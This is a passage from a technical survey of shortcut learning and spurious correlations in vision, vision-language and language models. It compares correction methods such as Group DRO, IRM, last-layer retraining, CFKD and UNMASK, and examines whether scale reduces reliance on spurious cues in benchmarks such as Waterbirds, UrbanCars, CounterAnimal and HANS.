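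Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.7%. But the method still needed group labels for the validation images to choose how long to train the first network and how heavily to weight its errors. Choosing these settings by average accuracy instead removed much of the gain.

### Looking for rules that hold in every setting

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses training data from several settings and doesn't need to know the spurious cue. It looks for a representation Φ of the input such that a single classifier w on top of it is the best possible one in every setting e:

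min over Φ, w of Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises R_e(· ∘ Φ) for every e

R_e is the average loss in setting e. In the coloured digits from *ZIN*, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both settings, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The best weight for shape is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both settings. The best weight for colour is 1.39 in one and 2.20 in the other, so no single classifier based on colour is optimal in both. The constraint therefore excludes colour, even though colour predicts the label better than shape does.

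In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) examine how far this carries over to harder problems. They prove that, in a linear model with normally distributed cues, IRM can fail unless there are more settings than spurious dimensions. With too few settings, some combination of spurious cues can look stable in all of them, and a rule that uses this combination may have a lower loss than the intended rule. The digits are an easy case because they have two settings and only one spurious cue, whereas photographs may have hundreds of spurious cues.

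Their objection to IRM with nonlinear models is more serious. A flexible network can come very close to satisfying the IRM objective by ignoring the spurious cues on inputs like those in training and using them everywhere else. On sufficiently different test data, such a network behaves like one trained with ERM. So IRM offers no guarantee in the situation its inventors designed it for. The proof shows that such solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training always finds them.

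### Retraining the last layer

The network may have already learned the core cue but give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network with ERM, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. The last layer only computes weighted sums of features from the rest of the network, so it can't recognise a bird unless those features already represent one.

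On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The table sets it beside the other two methods.

| Method | Images that need group labels | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | training and validation | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | held-out set | 74.9% | 92.9% |

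The rows come from different papers with different versions of ordinary training, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable. Retraining one layer still did about as well as retraining the whole network with Group DRO, which reached 91.4% in the two later papers' comparisons.

The result fits the earlier finding by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith that an ordinary ResNet-50 encodes a lot of information about shape that its classifications don't reflect. It also makes the failure on Waterbirds look less severe, because the network had features that represented the bird but relied too much on the background. But Kirichenko and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, which contains many species of bird. The bird features may have come from that training, so the experiment doesn't show that a network learns the core cue from a biased dataset alone.

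All these methods depend on information that ordinary training lacks. Group DRO needs someone to identify the spurious cue and label it across the whole training set, while last-layer retraining needs those labels only for a smaller sample. Just Train Twice needs them to choose its hyperparameters, and IRM needs data from environments in which the spurious correlation varies. We would expect this from the underdetermination argument. But a small amount of information can be enough, since retraining the last layer on a modest balanced sample corrected most of the errors on Waterbirds.

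### When there is more than one shortcut

Real images have many spurious cues, whereas Waterbirds has a single known one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a test with two. The task is to classify a car as an urban or a country model. In the training images, both the background and an object beside the car usually match the label. The test images vary the two cues separately, which shows how much a network relies on each.

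Methods given labels for only one of the two cues often reduced reliance on that cue but increased reliance on the other. A developer who checked only for reliance on the background would have reported an improvement.

The log-odds weights from the cows-and-camels example show how this can happen even to an ideal predictor. Suppose that the car itself indicates the right label 90% of the time, while the background and the object each do so 95% of the time, independently of one another. The weights are 2.20 for the car and 2.94 for each spurious cue. Now take an image in which only the object is misleading:

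- with all three cues: 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20, so the answer is right
- without the background: 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, so the answer is wrong

The model's weight on the object hasn't changed, but the background had been cancelling the object's effect, so removing the background shortcut exposed the object shortcut. Real networks may also shift weight from one spurious cue to the other during retraining, which would make the problem worse.

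### Eight images per group

Most successful tests of these methods had dozens or hundreds of examples of the rare groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used far fewer in four of its five image tasks. Each of the four had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with a spurious cue that matched the label up to 98% of the time. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth task, classifying ovarian follicles by maturity, kept the natural correlation between maturity and follicle size and had at least 93 training images per group.

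They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each task and then tried to correct it. One method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, the network responded to a spurious cue, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the group labels are correct, though CFKD does not use group labels.

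| Task (spurious cue) | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Tumour in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Follicle maturity (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Last-layer retraining helped most on the follicles, where it had the most data, and barely at all on the squares and blond hair. This is not a fair test of the method as Kirichenko and colleagues proposed it. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the layer on images from the original training set. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. They also applied Group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, rather than from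 the start of training. The study therefore measures how these methods perform when they are applied late and with little data, which is a realistic situation in medicine.

CFKD had the best average over the groups in six of nine comparisons. But the teacher that stood in for a human expert was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD received information about the intended rule in another form. In a second version of the tumour task, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% with CFKD. Bender is one of the method's inventors, so an independent test would be useful.

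Choosing between corrected models was difficult with most methods. With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that gets half of these images right in general has a one in four chance of scoring 100%. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores 100% is over 99%. Delzer and Bender found that validation scores often overestimated test performance and were sometimes highest for the wrong settings.

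*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared methods that try to separate the features a network uses for the diagnosis from those for the spurious cue. In a test on handwritten digits that reversed the training correlation between digit and writing style, the methods gained between 3% and about 10% over ordinary training. Only one of them beat rebalancing the data alone when combined with rebalancing, which suggests that rebalancing is hard to improve on when the cue is known.

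### Finding the cues automatically

Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain group labels without specifying the cue in advance. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes how much each part of an image, or each internal feature, contributed to the network's answer, then groups images with similar patterns for a person to inspect. SpRAy separated bright from dark backgrounds almost perfectly, but it found no usable groups for gender and tended to sort the portraits by background colour instead. In the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that occurred in only one class. The bar may be a real shortcut, but it wasn't the one they were looking for.

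For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false. One pattern might be that the hypothesis contains a negation. The system runs the programs on 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.

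The work on premise-free classifiers showed that finding a pattern in the data does not establish that a model uses it. UNMASK therefore has a language model edit examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier then gives a lower probability to the label associated with the pattern, it was using the pattern. The same programs then divide the training data into groups for methods such as last-layer retraining.

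On MultiNLI, UNMASK selected ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this pattern was strongly associated with one label. UNMASK's rediscovery of known artifacts is encouraging but not conclusive, because the language model that proposes the patterns may have learned about them from published papers.

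The corrections worked differently on MultiNLI and on CivilComments, where mentions of demographic groups are the spurious cue.

| Test | Model | Ordinary training | After correction | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, overall accuracy | BERT | 52.4% | 65.0% | product of experts |
| HANS, overall accuracy | RoBERTa | 74.5% | 78.6% | product of experts |
| CivilComments, worst group | BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% | last-layer retraining |
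| CivilComments, worst group | RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% | last-layer retraining |

A product of experts trains the main model alongside a simple model that uses only the suspected shortcuts, so the main model learns less from examples that those shortcuts already explain. The version in the table also reweights the groups.

On CivilComments, last-layer retraining with automatic groups matched the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with hand-labelled ones. UNMASK found terms for six of the eight demographic identities, missing "male" and "female". On MultiNLI, however, retraining only BERT's last layer lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 percentage points without making the model more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that this happens because the last layer can't reweight syntactic patterns spread across three labels. This result limits the claim that networks have already learned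 the core cue. BERT's features seem good enough to judge toxicity without the demographic terms, but its last layer apparently can't recover who did what to whom from those features.

Removing the artifacts that UNMASK found did not make the models good at inference. BERT trained with a basic product of experts scored 63.8% on HANS but only 22.9% to 29.9% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, where guessing would score about 33%. The below-chance scores partly reflect how Adversarial NLI was built, since its writers kept only examples that had fooled similar models, but they still show that many errors remain after the correction.

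As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on film reviews. It found words that predicted the sentiment, but removing them while preserving the sentiment had almost no effect on the classifier. They consider this the correct result, because sentiment words are what the task measures. The test would be less likely to detect a classifier that counted favourable words and ignored negation. If an edit replaces "amazing" with "wonderful", such a classifier gives the same answer, so the edit doesn't expose the shortcut.

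UNMASK can find only cues that can be written as a short program, such as a word, a sentence length or a list. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses topic and style. Its edits also may not isolate a single pattern, because rewriting a sentence to remove one pattern may change others, and the system often removes several together. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

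## Whether scale reduces shortcuts in vision models

Correcting a shortcut usually takes some information about the spurious cue, which developers often lack, so it would help if shortcuts faded as networks and datasets grew. Whether they do may depend on what grows. "Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the number of training images or the variety of their sources, and earlier results suggest different effects for each. More parameters let a network represent subtler rules, but they also help it memorise exceptions to the shortcut, which is how larger networks can do worse on rare groups. More images from the same source add exceptions without changing the correlation between cue and label, while more varied sources can weaken that correlation. Large models usually have more of all three, so comparing a small old model with a large new one can't show which mattered.

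### Learning from captions

Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and models like it. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. The training data are captioned images, mostly from the web. Training moves each image's list towards the list for its own caption and away from the lists for other captions in the same batch.

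To classify images, the user writes a text t_c for each class c, such as "a photo of a cow". The model picks the class whose text is most similar to the image x:

f(x) = argmax over c of sim(φ_I(x), φ_T(t_c))

Here φ_I and φ_T are the two networks, and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no training on the task itself.

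CLIP can still learn shortcuts. If captions that mention polar bears mostly accompany pictures of snow, snow helps to match images with captions. However, a zero-shot model is not trained on the training set of a benchmark such as Waterbirds, where the experimenters control the correlation. Its errors on a rare group may come from a similar correlation on the web, or from text prompts that suit one class better than another. This makes worst-group accuracy harder to interpret for zero-shot models than for networks trained on the benchmark.

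### Early signs of progress

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared people with dozens of networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The best networks were at least as accurate as people on most sets. Networks trained on far more images than ImageNet contains made errors more like people's, though still clearly different.

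Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, trained a network called ViT-22B on about four billion images. Its shape bias on images with conflicting shape and texture was 87%, compared with 22% for the original ResNet-50 and about 96% for people. This shows that a network can largely lose the texture bias, but it doesn't show that size was the cause, because ViT-22B was also trained on more images from a different source. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had already made a ResNet-50 favour shape by changing only its data augmentation and training time.

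In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the source of the images, the use of captions in training, the training objective and the text prompts. The source of the images mattered most, and the other factors contributed little or nothing. This fits the theory that variety helps more than quantity, although the tests covered natural changes between image collections in general and did not isolate spurious cues.

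### Shortcuts that return with a new classifier

A model that resists a shortcut in zero-shot use can lose this resistance after a classifier is trained on its output. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares 89 models on images with and without the usual spurious cues for their class. It measures effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy without the cues exceeds what its accuracy with them would predict. Training a linear ImageNet classifier on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder significantly reduced the model's effective robustness.

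Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found the same difference with another test in *From What to How*. They collected images that a CLIP model wrongly associates with a class, then measured how well models distinguished them from true members of the class. Text prompts did better than linear classifiers trained on the image network's output when the confusion came from a spurious visual cue, but worse when the class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the image contained writing.

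Larger CLIP models consistently did better on this test. They were also better at telling a class from unrelated classes, so part of the gain may come from better general recognition.

Dreyer and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, using a CLIP-type model specialised for skin lesions. Adding a red tint to the pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The tint made the classifier less likely to predict melanoma in both groups, which is good evidence that it treated redness as a sign that a lesion was harmless. When they added random variation in redness to the training data, the drop in melanoma accuracy shrank from 20.6 to 5.1 percentage points.

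### Comparing 194 models

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) report the largest comparison so far in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They ran zero-shot tests on 194 public models from 16 families, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and 13 million to 12.8 billion training images. They measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which has one spurious cue (gender), and UrbanCars, which has two (the background and an object beside the car).

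The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Most of these models cut an image into square patches, so the last row reflects how finely they divide it.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
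| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models did better on ImageNet, but model size barely predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy also predicted it poorly. Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

The prompts account for part of this. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 standard phrasings, the correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is statistically distinguishable from zero with 194 models. The relationship is still much weaker than on ImageNet, but the claim that model size becomes irrelevant holds only for the original prompts. The correlation with the number of training images also rose, to 0.49.

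#### Models that differ only in size

Newer models tend to be larger and to have better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues also picked out 11 groups of models that differ only in size. Within each group, they compared each model with every smaller one, which gave 26 comparisons in total.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change with a larger model, in percentage points | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |
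| Comparisons in which the larger model did better | 25 | 10 | 12 |
| Comparisons in which it did worse | 1 | 16 | 13 |

The average loss of 4.2 points on UrbanCars is weak evidence that larger models are worse, because the individual changes ranged from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35. Among the CLIP models trained on the LAION-2B web collection, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, in order of increasing size. Two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, account for the entire average loss. Their nine comparisons average a loss of 14.9 points, while the other 17 average a gain of 1.5.

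Such swings are hard to explain by reliance on context alone. A model that ignored context but tended to answer "country car" might classify 90% of country cars and 40% of urban cars correctly. Its worst-group accuracy would be 40%, even though it used no shortcut. Zero-shot models can easily have such a bias, because the prompts for the two classes are not calibrated against each other.

Sarridis and colleagues' breakdown of the UrbanCars images is more informative, because it separates images by whether the cues match the car:

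| Test images | Correlation with parameters | Correlation with training images |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| The background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| The object beside the car conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

They conclude that larger models get better at exploiting context, which helps when the context agrees with the car. The figures support a milder claim, that larger models were no worse on the conflicting images but had a smaller advantage there. A misleading background hardly reduced that advantage, while a misleading object halved it. Perhaps larger models also recognise the cow beside the car more reliably, and web captions associate cows with pickup trucks.

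#### More data and filtered data

Worst-group accuracy remained more clearly linked to the number of training images, but part of that link comes from models that recognise very little. CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, comes in four sizes, and the table shows the average scores of the models trained on each size.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
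|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

A model with 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet can barely tell objects apart, so its failure on UrbanCars doesn't show that it relies on shortcuts. Beyond a billion images, the UrbanCars figure stopped rising even though the other two improved greatly. One would expect this if more data from the same source preserved the relevant correlations. The comparison is rough because the averaged models also differ in size.

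*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that a larger training set doesn't guarantee less reliance on backgrounds. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds over water but 70.1% over land. It was more sensitive to the background than CLIPpy, which has a modified design and was trained on 12 million pairs.

Filtering training data might matter more than adding more of it. Sarridis and colleagues report that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the 25-point difference "to curation alone", but this is too strong. DFNDR-2B comes from the project that produced MobileCLIP2, and most models trained on it belong to that family, so the difference may partly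 reflect the models. The project also added extra training signals to the data. Models trained on DFN-2B, which uses the same filtering approach without those signals, averaged 62.8%.

Other filtered datasets did no better than unfiltered ones. DataComp-1B is a filtered selection from the same pool as CommonPool-1B. Filtering raised ImageNet accuracy from 54.0% to 77.3% but did not raise worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, where models trained on either dataset averaged 62.0%. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, which is also curated, averaged only 49.7%. There is no particular reason to expect a filter that keeps images whose captions describe them well to remove the correlation between trucks and fields.

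### Unusual backgrounds in real photographs

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, reached different conclusions on both size and filtering. Their test set, CounterAnimal, contains about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the wildlife-sighting website iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and, for each animal, compared a CLIP model's accuracy on its best and worst backgrounds. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

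Larger models lost less accuracy on the hard backgrounds. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the error rate on hard backgrounds to the error rate on easy ones, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model trained on LAION-2B, from smallest to largest | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
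| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

The drop nearly halved, so a user of the largest model would see far fewer errors on unusual backgrounds. Larger models made fewer errors on both hard and easy backgrounds, but the ratio between the two did not fall, and every model made almost twice as many errors on the hard ones. Filtering the training data had a similar effect. For ViT-L/14, replacing LAION-2B with DataComp-1B reduced the drop from 16.0 to 9.4 points, while the ratio stayed at 1.9. Wang and colleagues can therefore say that scale and filtering help, but neither reduced the relative effect of the background.

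They also report that networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on these photographs than CLIP models did. This doesn't show that ImageNet networks rely less on backgrounds in general, because CounterAnimal targets CLIP's weaknesses. It includes only animals for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. Wang and colleagues point out that the older test sets on which CLIP looked robust targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet networks.

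#### Whether the background causes the errors

Photographs with different backgrounds can differ in other ways. Flamingos against the sky are probably flying, for example, while flamingos in water are standing. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue that such differences explain most of the errors on CounterAnimal. They divided each image into regions, blocked the model from using each region in turn, and measured how much this weakened the image's match with the label the model had chosen. If the most important regions lay mainly outside the animal, they counted the error as caused by the background.

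By this measure, the background caused 6.2% of the errors on CounterAnimal's easy images and 7.3% of those on its hard images. The model got 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, so the background caused errors on about 2.0% of all easy images and 3.4% of all hard ones. That 1.4-point difference accounts for less than a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the two sets. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, for example by labelling a jaguar a cheetah.

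The method probably underestimates the effect of backgrounds. A picture of a jaguar may match "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally well, and a grassy background could then make "cheetah" the better match. Most of the support for "cheetah" would still come from the animal, so the method would not count this as an error caused by the background.

Removing the background is a more direct test. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to cut out each object and place it on plain grey. They compared CounterAnimal's easy and hard images with and without backgrounds, and they too argue that backgrounds alone can't explain the gap. On UrbanCars, by contrast, accuracy on the cut-out objects reached 100% in some cases. This is an upper limit because the method depends on selecting the right object, and one version uses the correct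 label to do so. The result still suggests that many failures on UrbanCars come from the context rather than an inability to recognise the car.

Agarwal and colleagues also built a test set, COVAR, that varies the background more systematically. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average, but by more than 50 for some classes and hardly at all for others. Some of the loss may come from the editing itself.

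Among models trained on LAION-2B, larger ones were slightly more accurate on COVAR, but the background accounted for about the same share of their errors: 16.9% for ViT-L/14, 16.4% for ViT-H/14 and 17.8% for ViT-bigG/14. This agrees with the constant ratio in CounterAnimal. Object size and patch size had larger effects. Shrinking the object roughly doubled the background's share of errors for most models. Using patches of 32 pixels instead of 16 raised it from 14.2% to 23.6% in models trained on DataComp-1B, although their image resolution also differed slightly. In Sarridis and colleagues' matched comparisons, larger patches also lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, by 6.8 points on average.

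### What captions leave out

Greater variety helps only if the sources differ in the relevant respect, and nearly everyone who writes captions shares some habits. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out when they describe a picture. For example, nobody captions a photograph of a dog "there are no parrots", and few people mention that the dog is to the left of a cat. They estimate that only 0.1% of LAION-2B's captions describe a visible spatial relation and that another 0.1% contain a meaningful negation.

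In tests of 32 CLIP models, increasing the model size or the amount of data didn't help with spatial relations or with judging what happened before or after an event. Scale did help with counting, which captions mention more often. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't improve spatial relations either, since speakers of those languages apparently omit the same things.

Most of these failures show a missing skill rather than reliance on a spurious cue, but negation is an exception. The negation test asked models to choose between four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red". Three named a property that the object had, and the correct one named a property that it lacked. Five models of different sizes chose correctly in only 11.5% to 13.2% of cases, while guessing would score 25%. Scores this far below chance indicate that the models ignored "not" and matched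 captions to properties that were present. This is a shortcut because matching the words for visible things works for almost every caption on the web but fails when "not" reverses the meaning.

Models that generate text did better, especially commercial ones whose training data are not public. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on spatial relations and 64.7% on negation. These models differ from CLIP in architecture, size and data, so the comparison doesn't show why they did better. An experiment with human writers suggests that targeted data could help. When Kamath and colleagues asked people to mention what was absent, 52% of the captions contained a negation, compared with 2% under the instructions for a standard caption dataset.

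### Models that answer questions about images

Shortcuts also occur in large vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts among GPT-4o's errors instead of guessing at likely cues. The model had answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers selected the errors that seemed to come from a spurious cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene.

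Yang and colleagues then generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They retained a case only if the cue lowered the accuracy of one or more of three models by at least 30 points. This left 124 spurious patterns, each with one original image and ten generated ones.

On the original images, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, and the best reached 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. The scores on the original images are low partly because those images were chosen for having fooled GPT-4o, but they also show that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Spuriosity Rankings* similarly found that the classes that suffered most without their spurious cues were largely the same across image classifiers, with an average correlation of 0.69.

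The generated images with the cue allow a fairer comparison:

| Model | Generated images with the spurious cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 50.0% | 85.5% |
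| o4-mini | 51.5% | 82.0% |

Within the Llama and Qwen families, larger models did not score higher than smaller ones. The best scores came from o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI models trained to reason before answering, but both still scored more than 30 points lower than they did on ordinary questions. Both date from spring 2025, so the results do not describe the leading models of late 2026.

A warning in the prompt had a larger effect than model size. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the generated images rose from 42.9% to 58.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points. The model could therefore often detect the relevant evidence but relied on it too little without the warning.

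Further training helped most. Yang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on generated images for some of the patterns and tested it on other patterns. Accuracy on the original images rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. They suggest that the model had learned to ignore distracting cues in general, and that part of its earlier performance on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts. The model may also have learned a new shortcut, which is to reject the most obvious answer. That answer is wrong throughout this training set but often right elsewhere, so the shortcut would produce the same gain and loss.

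## Shortcuts in large language models and agents

Language inference allows a cleaner test of scale than CLIP does, because researchers can fine-tune models of different sizes on the same MultiNLI sentences. They can then test the models on HANS, the set on which BERT wrongly predicted entailment from word overlap and on which guessing scores 50%. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) did this in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, with models that also differed in how much text they were pretrained on.

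| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Both a larger model and more pretraining text helped. Tu and colleagues attributed the improvement to training examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, rather than to grammar learned from the extra text. MultiNLI contains 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the answer is not entailment. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably with a stricter criterion.) Tu and colleagues sorted the non-entailment examples by word overlap and deleted those with the most overlap first. After they deleted 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models did no better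 on HANS than guessing. Deleting the same number of random examples made no difference.

Pretraining therefore helped the models generalise from a few exceptions, but they still needed those exceptions. The deleted share was about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727, so the models probably learned from near-exceptions as well.

The exceptions also took longer to learn. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped training at the best MultiNLI score would have missed most of the improvement on HANS. The original shortcut is still easy to reproduce. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied standard fine-tuning to BERT in 2026, it got 9.5% of the misleading overlap sentences right, 1.4% of the subsequence ones and 5.3% of the constituent ones.

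Pretraining helped much less with paraphrases. A large set of question pairs from Quora contains 247 pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning. On a test made of such pairs, the pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%, and BERT without pretraining scored 40.6%. The number of exceptions a model needs depends on how difficult they are, and these sentences are harder than those in HANS, averaging 20.7 words instead of 9.2. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on the paraphrases.

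### Prompted models and the old heuristics

People usually prompt a large language model instead of fine-tuning it on a dataset such as MultiNLI, so any shortcut it uses comes from its earlier training or from the prompt. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested models of that period with Shortcut Suite, which combines sentences from HANS with altered sentences from MultiNLI. One alteration appends an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, and another adds a phrase such as "red is red" repeated five times. Neither changes the right answer. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when it answered directly and when it was prompted to reason step by step first.

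| Test | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI | 85.6% | 81.3% |
| Word overlap misleads | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Subsequence misleads | 73.5% | 61.3% |
| Constituent misleads | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Irrelevant negation added | 54.3% | 58.3% |
| Irrelevant repetition added | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| Premise in biblical style | 70.0% | 69.3% |

McCoy and colleagues' BERT had scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the three kinds of misleading sentence, so GPT-4 had largely given up these heuristics. (Guessing scores 50% on those rows and about 33% on the others.)

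GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often when a negated phrase was added, which resembles the old artifact in which "not" signals contradiction. Some of the loss probably comes from the strangeness of the added text, though, since repeated phrases without negation also lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with 31 for the negated ones. In a sentiment task, the same kind of negated phrase lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 93.0% to 90.2%.

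#### The claim that larger models do worse

Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Their main evidence comes from Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. The table shows accuracy on constituent sentences, such as the premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The artist slept". For the last two columns, the prompt included three solved MultiNLI examples.

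| Llama 2 | No examples, heuristic right | No examples, heuristic wrong | Three examples, heuristic right | Three examples, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 60.6% | 25.4% | 55.9% | 33.1% |
| 13 billion | 95.9% | 0.8% | 92.4% | 12.1% |
| 70 billion | 77.8% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 1.6% |

Without examples, the largest model was the most accurate on the misleading sentences and the middle-sized model was the least accurate. With three examples, accuracy on these sentences fell steadily as model size increased.

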